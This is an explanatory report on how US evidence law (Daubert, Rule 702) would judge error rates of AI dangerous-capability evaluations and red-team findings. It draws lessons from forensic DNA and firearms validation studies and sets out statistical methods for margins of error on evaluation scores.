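# Known error rates for dangerous capability evaluations and red-team findings

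## What does a court ask for when it asks for an error rate?

AI developers, government institutes and independent firms test large AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A *capability evaluation* measures whether, or how often, a model can do a specified task, in this case a dangerous one. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately attack a model to see whether they can get something harmful out of it. If a lawsuit depended on the result of either, an expert would have to explain that result to a judge and perhaps a jury. In a US federal court, the judge may first ask about the method's "known or potential" error rate.

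The phrase comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. The error rate is one of several considerations, and judges have wide latitude in how much weight to give it. The Court set no maximum rate. Federal law does require a showing that the method is reliable and an opinion that goes no further than the method supports. For AI testing, these may be harder to provide than an error rate.

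### The judge as gatekeeper

For most of the twentieth century, American courts left it to scientists to judge whether scientific evidence was reliable. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not won "general acceptance" among scientists, and courts across the country adopted general acceptance as their test. A judge who applied it could "essentially count heads", according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on scientific evidence for federal judges.

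*Daubert* ended that in the federal courts. The plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The trial court excluded their expert evidence because its methods (animal studies, analysis of the drug's chemical structure, a reanalysis of epidemiological data) lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had not adopted *Frye* as the only test. The trial judge, as "gatekeeper", would now decide whether the science was reliable, with general acceptance as one consideration. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented on this point, complaining that the majority was asking judges "to become amateur scientists".

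The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) contains the current text of the standard, in force since December 1, 2023, and notes by the advisory committee on the rules. A qualified witness may give an opinion if the proponent, the side offering the testimony, shows the court that four things are more likely than not true: (a) the witness's specialized knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, in a trial without one) understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact; (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data; (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

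Suppose an expert wants to testify that a model can write working attack code. Part (b) covers, among other things, how many tasks the expert gave the model and how many attempts it had at each. Part (c) covers whether success on tasks like these is a good sign of that ability. Part (d) covers whether the expert tested the version that the defendant sold, with the settings its customers had, and whether the opinion stays within what the results support. The judge has to make these findings only if the other side objects.

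*Daubert* gave judges five questions for assessing reliability: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards for carrying it out exist and are maintained, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. The committee's note of 2000 calls the list neither exclusive nor dispositive. A judge can therefore admit an expert who has no error rate, or exclude one with an excellent error rate if the expert's conclusion does not follow from the data.

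The Supreme Court also did not set a maximum error rate. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, it restated the factor as whether a technique has a "high" rate of error, but did not define "high". The factor also covers "potential" error, which seems to let judges consider errors that nobody has yet counted. The 2000 note refers to the technique's error rate "when applied", which suggests the rate for the technique as people actually use it, including any shortcuts they take.

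The committee came closest to asking for a number in its 2023 note, which was written mainly with forensic experts in mind. Under the note, the judge "should (where possible)" receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based "where appropriate" on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. The concern was an old one. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, written by a participant in the rule-making, describes an earlier request from Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic reliability. It could not, because notes may only explain genuine changes to the text. It is unclear whether a test of an AI model counts as forensic work in the note's sense, but a judge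 would have no obvious reason to ask less of it.

### How far an opinion may go beyond its data

Two later Supreme Court cases show what the gatekeeping judge does when the numbers are sound or missing. The plaintiff in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) was a Georgia electrician who had often put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals (PCBs). He developed small-cell lung cancer, but he had also smoked for about eight years. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed a different cancer after being injected with massive doses of concentrated PCBs. Four studies of human populations also gave his case little support. One found extra deaths but did not attribute them to PCBs, another found an increase that was not statistically significant, a third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also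 swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. The Court asked whether these particular studies supported this particular opinion. It did not hold that animal studies are worthless as evidence. It allowed a judge to find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" (quoted in the committee's notes in the U.S. Code), even if the expert gives an assurance that the data support the opinion.

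This could affect AI testing. A laboratory may test a model with its safeguards switched off, on a simulated network with no defenders, and give it far more computing time than an ordinary customer would buy. That is a reasonable way to learn what a model can do, but it doesn't by itself show that the product on sale would have helped a particular person commit a particular crime. An expert who claims that it would have helped needs some further basis for saying so. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part in *Joiner*, objected that the majority had assessed the studies one at a time, when scientists often weigh them together. AI developers may make the same argument, because they tend to rest a safety conclusion on several tests, none of which would be enough to support it alone.

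In *Kumho Tire*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must screen technical and experience-based testimony for reliability, as they do scientific testimony, although the *Daubert* factors may or may not suit a given field. A tire on a minivan had blown out in 1993, and one passenger died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, expected a tire that failed from underinflation or overloading to show at least two of four physical signs. If it did not, he blamed a defect. He found a little of each sign on this tire, but judged all of it insignificant and concluded that the tire was defective. The trial judge excluded his testimony because he saw no peer review of the method, no indication of its error rate and no general acceptance. The Supreme Court agreed that the judge could exclude it. It said a judge may sensibly ask how often an engineer's method "has produced erroneous results", and that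 an expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field practice.

A red-teamer is closer to Carlson than to an epidemiologist, because much of the skill is craft, such as knowing which rewordings tend to work and recognizing a dangerous answer on sight. The 2000 note accepts experience as a basis for testimony, but the witness has to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is sufficient to support it. The note also says that the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely it is that the court should exclude the testimony. A witness who can offer only "this output looked dangerous to me", with no criteria that somebody else could apply, therefore risks exclusion.

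The Supreme Court sent the Bendectin case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which added another consideration in 1995. It asked whether the experts' opinions grew out of research "independent of the litigation" or were developed for testimony. The court reasoned that independent research has already had to satisfy funders and institutions, which is some evidence of its quality. The Bendectin experts had done their research for the lawsuits, without peer review, and the plaintiffs lost again.

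This is a preference, and the National Academies chapter describes its limits. An expert without independent research can point to another objective source, such as a journal article or a professional body's policy statement, to show that at least a recognized minority of scientists works this way. In *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), the Ninth Circuit faulted a trial judge for giving the preference too much weight. Moreover, the court's concern in 1995 was about research into whether a drug can cause a kind of injury at all. Nobody studies whether it injured a particular patient until that patient is hurt, and by then a lawsuit is already expected.

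The preference for work done independently of litigation has an odd effect on AI tests. An evaluation that a developer published when it released a model is independent of a lawsuit filed two years later, though it is hardly independent of the developer. A red-team exercise that the plaintiff's lawyers paid for starts at a disadvantage, unless the question is how the exact version in dispute behaved with the plaintiff's settings. Nobody may have had a reason to test that before the lawsuit.

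### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether the jury hears an expert (*admissibility*), and the jury decides how far to believe an expert who has testified (*weight*). *Daubert* blurred the line a little by recommending cross-examination and contrary evidence as the way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Some courts took this to mean that they should admit shaky experts and let the jury decide whether the data sufficed. The 2023 amendment corrected this reading by stating explicitly that the proponent must persuade the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. Only objections that remain after that finding go to weight.

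The committee's example of a weight question is an expert who has a sufficient basis but has not read every study that exists. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), the basis was insufficient. Two experts attributed a man's mesothelioma to asbestos on his father's work clothes, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work, and the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the railroad. *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola* (1998) is perhaps the most useful case for anybody with an imperfect measurement. A pharmacologist had estimated a dead driver's cocaine dose from the drug's half-life, which varies from person to person. The trial judge excluded the estimate, but the appeals court reversed because the technique had real support in the literature and the judge had "set the bar too high". The proponent has to show that the opinion is reliable, which is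 a lower standard than showing that it is right.

The amendment was also aimed at overstatement. In *United States v. Machado-Erazo* (2018), an expert testified to the precise location of a defendant's phone when the technology could place it only within a general area, and the appeals court held that the trial judge should not have allowed the testimony. In *United States v. Protho* (2022), a fibre analyst told the jury that her method could never show that a fibre came from one source and no other, and the Seventh Circuit approved her testimony. A concurring judge thought the analyst should not have testified at all, because the government had not shown that her method was reliable. Limiting a claim therefore helps an expert satisfy part (d) of the rule, but it may not be enough if nobody has shown that the method is accurate.

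An AI expert can defend testimony that a model solved 12 of 50 tasks under stated conditions much more easily than testimony that the model "can hack" or "is safe", though lawyers usually want the second kind.

Outcomes will vary from one courtroom to the next. Appeals courts decide for themselves whether the trial judge used the right legal framework, but they overturn the ruling itself only for abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same evaluation and both be upheld on appeal. In its 2000 note, the committee reviewed the cases after *Daubert* and found that rejection of expert testimony was the exception.

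### What the tests are, and how each can be wrong

In a simple capability evaluation, a tester might give a model 40 exercises, in each of which it must break into a deliberately weak computer system and read a hidden file. The model gets ten attempts, or *runs*, at each exercise, and the tester reports the share of runs that succeed. A *false positive* is a conclusion that the model has a capability it lacks. This could happen if the model had memorized solutions from the internet and would fail on any system it had not seen. A *false negative* is a conclusion that the model lacks a capability it has. This could happen if the tester cut each run off too early or left out a tool that a real attacker would supply. Researchers call the resulting shortfall the elicitation gap.

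In a red-team exercise, a tester might spend a week rewording requests for nerve-agent instructions to get a recipe from the model. The red-team finding is either the harmful output the tester reports or a *clean result*, which is a report that a deliberate effort produced no harmful output. A reported recipe is a false positive if it is chemical nonsense and the grader believed it because of its confident tone. A clean result is a false negative if a different wording would have produced the recipe.

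Each of these errors has its own rate, with its own denominator. If a test flags 80 of 100 models known to have a capability and 10 of 100 known to lack it, its false negative rate is 20% and its false positive rate is 10%. The chance that a flagged model has the capability also depends on how common the capability is, so a 10% false positive rate doesn't mean that 90% of flagged models have it. If only 50 of 1,000 models have the capability, the same test would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so fewer than a third of its 135 flags would be correct.

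The error rate a judge should care about depends on whether the test result is offered to show that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. A plaintiff who wants to prove that the model was dangerous relies on a positive finding, so the defence will ask about false positives. A developer who offers a clean result as evidence of safety should expect questions about false negatives.

### How such evidence could reach a court

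Product liability is the most obvious route. Someone harmed with a model's help sues the developer, claims that the product was defective, and calls an expert who has attacked the same model and got the same kind of help from it. In a consumer protection case, the dispute would be over the developer's statements. A company might advertise that its model refuses dangerous requests, and a regulator might offer test results showing that it often does not. In both cases the evidence is *about* an AI system. Courts have thought more about evidence that AI systems produce, for which the federal judiciary's rules committee proposed a separate Rule 707 in 2025. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) describes the case law on AI as limited and advises courts to examine each system and its use on the facts instead of relying on precedent.

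State safety laws offer another route. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, borrows most of its definitions and thresholds from those two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

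MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that private citizens cannot sue under any of the three laws. The laws may still matter in private lawsuits because they create records that plaintiffs' lawyers will read. Large developers in Illinois, for example, must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

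From January 1, 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits" of frontier models, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance. An auditor checking compliance can confirm that a company ran every test it promised to run without learning how often those tests give the wrong answer.

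The state laws could still lose their force, because a draft bill in Congress would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (June 2026). In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still treated all three laws as enacted.

An attorney general would probably enforce these laws in state court, where the federal Rule 702 does not apply. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use *Frye*. Illinois has written the general acceptance test into its evidence rules for novel scientific methods, and California applies a similar test from *People v. Kelly* (1976). Judges in these states might spend less time on the error rate and more on whether the field accepts the method.

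### The need for a known right answer

Every rate in the worked example above depended on the assumption that somebody already knew which models had the capability. Knowing the right answers in advance is realistic for some methods. To test the DNA software that a federal appeals court accepted in 2021, laboratories used mixtures they had prepared themselves, so they knew whose DNA was in each.

An AI model's abilities are not prepared in that way. They emerge from training, and the developer discovers them by testing, with much the same tools as everyone else. If a model fails a hacking evaluation, the only way to discover that it could have succeeded is to try again with better prompts, more time or further training. If it still fails, the question remains open. Some checks are possible in principle but out of the question, such as making a nerve agent to find out whether a model's recipe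 works. Even if a developer establishes an error rate for one model, it cannot assume that the rate holds for the next, which may respond differently to the same test.

An evaluator can still measure parts of the error, such as how much a score varies across different questions or runs, or how often a grader disagrees with experts. Those figures describe the test's consistency and the quality of its grading, but a consistent, well-graded test can still be wrong about what the model can do.

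## How have other technical methods shown their error rates?

Researchers find the error rate of a forensic method by testing it on samples whose origin they know and counting the wrong answers. They have done this for DNA software, and federal appeals courts have accepted the results. They have also done it for fingerprint and firearms examiners, but there the rate depends heavily on the study's design and on what counts as an error.

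### DNA software and prepared mixtures

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit considered DNA evidence from a pistol. Police in Michigan had found the gun in a chest belonging to the roommate of Daniel Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction and could not legally possess the gun. A state police analyst tested skin cells that three people had left on it, using STRmix, a program that estimates how much DNA each person contributed to a mixture and compares each contribution with a suspect's DNA. The program attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to another and 7% (eight or nine cells) to a third, whose profile matched Gissantaner's.

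STRmix expresses a match as a *likelihood ratio*. The DNA profile from the gun was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not. His cells could have reached the gun through a handshake with his roommate, so the ratio isn't the probability that he held it.

The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeals court reversed. It first considered whether the program could be tested. Laboratories can test it on mixtures they have prepared themselves, where a low ratio for a contributor is a false negative and a high ratio for anybody else is a false positive. In one peer-reviewed study using the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, the program correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time. Most of the false inclusions had low ratios, so the 0.9% error rate probably overstates the risk of a false inclusion at a ratio as high as 49 million, although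 the court had no separate figure for ratios of that size. The court also gave no false negative rate, which mattered less because the government was relying on a match.

By the time of the hearing, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix. People unconnected to its development had done at least two of the studies. The trial judge had wanted testing independent of the developer, but the appeals court held that peer review is generally enough. The appeals court also connected the low error rate to the existence of standards. An FBI-sponsored national association of forensic laboratories had written guidelines for such software, and an FBI audit confirmed that the Michigan laboratory followed them.

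The trial judge thought the laboratory had not shown that the program worked on so little DNA. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, points out that Gissantaner's 7% share was far below a 20% minimum. The appeals court found that the laboratory had tested harder samples, including one where the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA and another where the smallest contributor supplied 26 picograms (trillionths of a gram), compared with 49 on the gun. The FBI had run similar tests, and an article pooling data from 31 laboratories supported the program's use on small contributions.

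The Michigan laboratory had not reported false positive rates for the DNA mixtures most like the one on the gun. The Sixth Circuit treated that gap as a matter for cross-examination. A judge might be stricter today under the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. But the Third Circuit has since agreed with "substantially all" of the Sixth Circuit's points and accepted a second program, TrueAllele.

### Black-box studies

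A fingerprint or firearms examiner compares two sets of marks and judges whether they have the same source. Much of that judgment happens in the examiner's head, where nobody can check it. In a *black-box study*, researchers record how often examiners' answers are right without studying how they reach them.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued in 2016 that this is the only way to establish how reliable such a subjective method is. It called for enough samples that resemble real casework, blind testing, and a protocol that doesn't change partway through, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025). PCAST also wanted experts to report the upper confidence limit along with the observed error rate. Researchers calculate this limit so that the true rate would fall below it in 95% of repeated studies.

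PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison by these criteria, but warned that its false positive rate was "likely to be higher than expected by many jurors". The upper limit on that rate was one false match in 306 conclusive comparisons in an FBI study, and one in 18 in a study by a Florida police laboratory. In 2018 Garrett and Mitchell, whose work the National Academies guide summarizes, reviewed about twenty years of fingerprint proficiency tests and found averages of 7% false positives and 7% false negatives. Proficiency tests are meant to check examiners, so 7% is not an estimate for real cases. It is still high, because these tests tend to be easy. The president of a company that supplies them has said that its customers prefer easy tests.

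The Department of Justice rejected PCAST's claim that only black-box studies can establish an error rate. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objected that the studies measure individual examiners rather than the method, and that they leave out the second examiner who checks the work in an accredited laboratory. He also said that one of PCAST's fingerprint figures was based on a calculation error. The objection about the second examiner is the most serious, because a good check would make errors rarer in practice than in the studies.

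### Firearms and the answer "inconclusive"

PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms examiners, and the error rate in that study depends on how one counts the examiners who declined to decide. The Supreme Court of Maryland considered this dispute in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023). An examiner had testified that four bullets and a fragment from the scene of the fatal shooting of Abruquah's roommate were fired from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. The court examined the error rate in detail because Maryland had adopted the *Daubert* standard in 2020.

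Under the profession's leading method, an examiner compares microscopic marks and reports "identification", "elimination" or one of three grades of "inconclusive". An identification requires "sufficient agreement" between the marks, but there is no numerical threshold for sufficiency.

In the 2014 study that PCAST approved, the Ames Laboratory of the US Department of Energy sent 218 examiners 15 sets of cartridge cases each. Every set contained three cases from one gun and a fourth that might or might not have come from it. In 1,090 sets, all four cases came from the same gun, and examiners wrongly ruled out a match four times, a false negative rate of 0.4%. In the other 2,180 sets, the fourth case came from a different gun. Examiners declared 22 false matches in these sets, 20 of them made by five people, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

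The false positive rate is 22 out of 2,180, or 1.0%, if inconclusive answers count as correct. Excluding them leaves 1,445 comparisons and raises the rate to 1.5%. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, quotes this as PCAST's figure of one in 66, with an upper limit of one in 46. If inconclusive answers count as errors, there are 757 errors in 2,180 comparisons, or 34.7%.

The gap was wider in a larger Ames study, completed in 2020 with 173 examiners. For bullets from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of comparisons, correctly ruled out a match in 33.8%, and answered "inconclusive" in 65.3%.

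| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Cartridge cases, 2014 | Bullets, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Left out | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Counted as errors | 34.7% | 66.0% |

The Ames researchers defended the top row, arguing that "inconclusive" is the only proper answer when a bullet carries too few usable marks. PCAST used the middle row. The defence expert in *Abruquah*, the law professor David Faigman, argued for the bottom row because every sample had a known right answer and examiners could protect their scores by declining the hard ones. He put the 2020 study's error rate at 53% for matching and non-matching bullets combined, about the same as "flipping a coin".

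Faigman's method exaggerates the risk of false identifications, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not told a jury that the bullet came from the defendant's gun. But an inconclusive answer can still harm a defendant, because a correct elimination might have led to an acquittal. Poor samples alone don't seem to explain these answers, since in 2014 examiners gave them for a third of the pairs from different guns and only about 1% of the pairs from the same gun.

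The Maryland court was more concerned about what examiners do in real cases. Those in the studies knew that researchers were watching and that "inconclusive" would not count against them. Nobody had shown that examiners answer "inconclusive" as often when police are waiting for a result. If examiners in the 2014 study had turned one in ten of their inconclusive answers into matches, the false positive rate would have risen from 1.0% to about 4.4%. In a similar calculation for the bullets in the 2020 study, the court counted as false matches only the inconclusive answers in which the examiner had seen almost enough agreement for an identification, and the rate rose from 0.7% to 10.1%.

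The court held, by four votes to three, that the examiner could tell the jury that the marks on the bullets were consistent with Abruquah's revolver, but could not say without qualification that the bullets came from it. Abruquah got a new trial. The majority called the low false positive rate by far the most persuasive evidence for the testimony, but did not think the record showed that the rate applied to casework. Justice Hotten, dissenting, would have left the decision to the trial judge.

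Some statisticians go further than the majority did, concluding in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) that every study they found had flaws grave enough to invalidate it and that firearms examiners' error rates remain unknown. Courts have mostly not followed them. The Supreme Court of Maryland acknowledged that even limits like its own were still a minority position. In 2025 a lower Maryland appeals court upheld testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of the evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). Doubts about the error rate have changed what examiners in Maryland may say but have not stopped them from testifying.

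### More precision than anybody has checked

An expert can also use a method that courts accept to make a more precise claim than anyone has examined. This happened in the phone-location case mentioned earlier, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Noe Machado-Erazo* (2018). An FBI agent used phone records to show which cell towers had connected to the suspects' phones around the time of a gang murder. The government told the judge before trial that he would give only the general location of each phone, and the judge allowed that. At trial he testified that phones had been within half a mile of a particular tower. Hours earlier, the government had given the defence a document stating that most towers have a radius of one or two miles, though larger and smaller radii are also common.

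The D.C. Circuit objected to the specific distances because the government had not properly disclosed them and no judge had considered whether the method could support them. The defendants did not dispute the general method, and the court did not find that the half-mile figure was wrong. It upheld the convictions because the other evidence was strong.

Mealey's *Cell Site Locations Expert Improperly Admitted In Murder Case* (2025) reports that the District of Columbia's local appeals court reversed a man's murder convictions in November 2025 because the trial court had not properly analysed a cell-location expert's evidence under Rule 702.

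### What a validation study needs

A persuasive error rate needs samples with known right answers, which should resemble real cases. The people judging the samples should not know the expected answers or, ideally, that they are taking a test. Researchers should report false positives and false negatives separately, and the study should cover the conditions of the case in court.

Tests with unrealistic samples can produce almost no errors. In one firearms study, 697 examiners compared 10,455 bullets fired through ten pistol barrels. They matched 10,447 correctly and reached no definite conclusion on the other eight. Every bullet had a match in the kit and the examiners knew it, so they could work partly by elimination. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, two of every 15 questioned samples had no match. The false positive rate was 2.1%, which PCAST described as 100 times higher than in studies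 where every sample had one.

Blind testing bears on the prosecutors' argument about second examiners. James Hamby, a firearms examiner with nearly 50 years' experience, testified in *Abruquah* that the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. He could not recall a case in which the two had disagreed. When the Ames researchers gave non-matching bullets to another examiner without revealing the earlier answer, the two examiners chose the same category only 31% of the time. Merging neighbouring categories raised agreement only to 49%. Knowing the first answer probably explains much of the agreement Hamby saw in casework, so second examiners may catch fewer errors than Kaminar supposes.

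A single overall error rate can hide a high rate of the error that matters. In the 2020 study, examiners wrongly eliminated the gun for 2.9% of matching bullets, about four times the rate of false matches among non-matching ones. A researcher could therefore change the overall rate by changing the proportion of matching bullets, even if the examiners' skill stayed the same.

The rate can also change with the equipment. In the same study, examiners correctly identified 89.7% of matching bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6% of those from Rugers. Abruquah's gun was a Taurus, and the court had little evidence of where a Taurus would fall in that range. Michigan's laboratory had better evidence on this point in *Gissantaner*, because it had tested mixtures with even less DNA than the one found on the gun in that case.

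An AI evaluator can in principle use realistic tasks, hide the expected result from graders, report the two kinds of error separately, and test the disputed version and settings. But the evaluator usually has no known right answer for that model.

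## How much does a score vary with the questions and the run?

Evaluators can measure how much a score varies by chance even when they don't know the correct score. The score would have been somewhat different if they had chosen other tasks that test the same skill, or if they had run the same tasks again, because the model can produce a different output each time.

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 hacking tasks, grouped into 40 families of five, with each family covering one kind of software flaw. The model attempts each task five times, and 300 of the 1,000 runs succeed. An expert wants to tell a court that the model succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge asks how far off that figure could be. The answer ranges from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on how the expert calculates it and what the 30% is supposed to describe.

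### Repeated runs at one task

The usual measure of chance error is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far a score would typically fall from its long-run average if the tester repeated the whole test. For a success rate p in n independent trials, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a rate of 0.3 and 1,000 trials, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.8 points, or a confidence interval from 27.2% to 32.8%. If the trials were independent, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

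But these trials are not independent. A model that fails a task because it doesn't know the flaw will probably fail all five times, and the last four failures add little to the first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how to handle this, borrowing methods that other sciences have long used to analyse experiments. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, assumes that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. The score on a question then has two parts: the model's average on that question, and the amount by which a particular run departs from that average. With n tasks and K runs at each, the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) is:

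(between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ K) ÷ n

Between-task variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs across tasks. Within-task variance measures how much the outcomes of single runs on a task vary around that chance. It is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and zero for a task it always solves or always fails.

Suppose the between-task variance in the example is 0.15 and the within-task variance, averaged over the tasks, is 0.06. They add up to 0.21, as they must for a success rate of 30%. The variance of the score is (0.15 + 0.06/5)/200, or 0.00081, and the margin is 5.6 points, twice the first answer from the same 1,000 runs.

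Running the same tasks more times would barely help, because it reduces only the within-task part. With 50 runs per task instead of five, the margin would still be 5.4 points. Miller gives a more favourable case, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. In that case, two runs per question cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

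Miller advises against making a model less random to reduce the variation between runs. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each by chance according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice, and at zero the model is supposed to take the most probable token every time. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. This removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, which repeated runs cannot reduce. If the probabilities range from one-third to 1 instead, temperature zero also changes the average score, from 67% to 75%. An expert who tested at temperature zero would also have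 to explain why the result applies to customers who used the product at its normal setting.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The 5.6-point margin is still calculated as if the 200 tasks were unrelated. A model that understands one kind of flaw well will tend to do well on all five tasks in that family, so the tester learns less from the fifth task than from the first. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the analyst takes each score's difference from the overall average, multiplies the two differences, and adds the product to the calculation. The products are mostly positive when the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the questions have nothing in common.

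If all the families are the same size, the correction multiplies the variance by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between their scores. For families of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the margin rises to 8.3 points.

| What the expert assumes | Variance of the score | 95% margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
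| 1,000 independent runs | 0.00021 | 2.8 points | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| 200 unrelated tasks, five runs each | 0.00081 | 5.6 points | 24.4% to 35.6% |
| 40 families of five related tasks, five runs each | 0.00178 | 8.3 points | 21.7% to 38.3% |

The 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 118 independent runs. With the same budget, the tester could have reduced the margin to 3.9 points by running 1,000 different tasks from 200 families once each.

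The size of the correction varies widely between tests. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three ordinary tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about nine. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. An expert therefore has to compute the correction from the data in the case and can't use one from another test.

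The problem may be worse in red-teaming. If a red-teamer tries 100 wordings of one request for nerve-agent instructions, and the correlation between the results is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. The 100 attempts then provide about as much evidence about dangerous requests in general as two independent attempts would.

Opposing experts could also disagree about what counts as a family. One might group the hacking tasks by type of flaw and the other by who wrote them, and they would get different margins of error. Statistics alone can't settle which grouping is right. The tester's position would be stronger if the grouping were on record before the results came in.

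Some cases will depend on comparing two versions of a model, for example if a plaintiff claims that an earlier version was safer. If both versions attempted the same tasks, the expert can estimate the difference more precisely by subtracting their scores task by task. Tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-task variance cancels. In Miller's example, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. His paper gives the reduction as a third, but his formula yields a half. Even with the variance halved, a test would need about 730 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Miller's figure of 969 assumes the one-third reduction.

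### This test, or tests like it

The 8.3-point margin applies to the model's performance on hacking tasks *of this kind*. A margin for its performance on only these 200 tasks would need a different calculation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew this distinction formally in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set *generalized accuracy*.

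Benchmark accuracy describes only the tasks in the benchmark, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The only uncertainty is how the model would do in further runs on them. In the example, the variance is 0.06/1,000 and the margin is 1.5 points. The expert can truthfully report 30% give or take 1.5 points for these tasks, or 30% give or take 8.3 points for tasks like them, but it would be a mistake to use the 1.5-point margin for the wider claim.

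Evaluators often don't say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, a common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A lawyer could therefore show a real difference between two products on a particular test without showing that it would hold on similar questions.

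Rule 702 requires an opinion to stay within what the method supports, so the choice between these margins is partly a legal one. An expert who testifies that the model solved 30% of a listed set of tasks needs only the narrow margin, but one who testifies about its hacking ability needs at least the wide one. Even the wide margin may be too small, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of some larger class. People usually write the tasks they can think of, have time to build and know how to grade, and no formula for the standard error accounts for that kind of selection.

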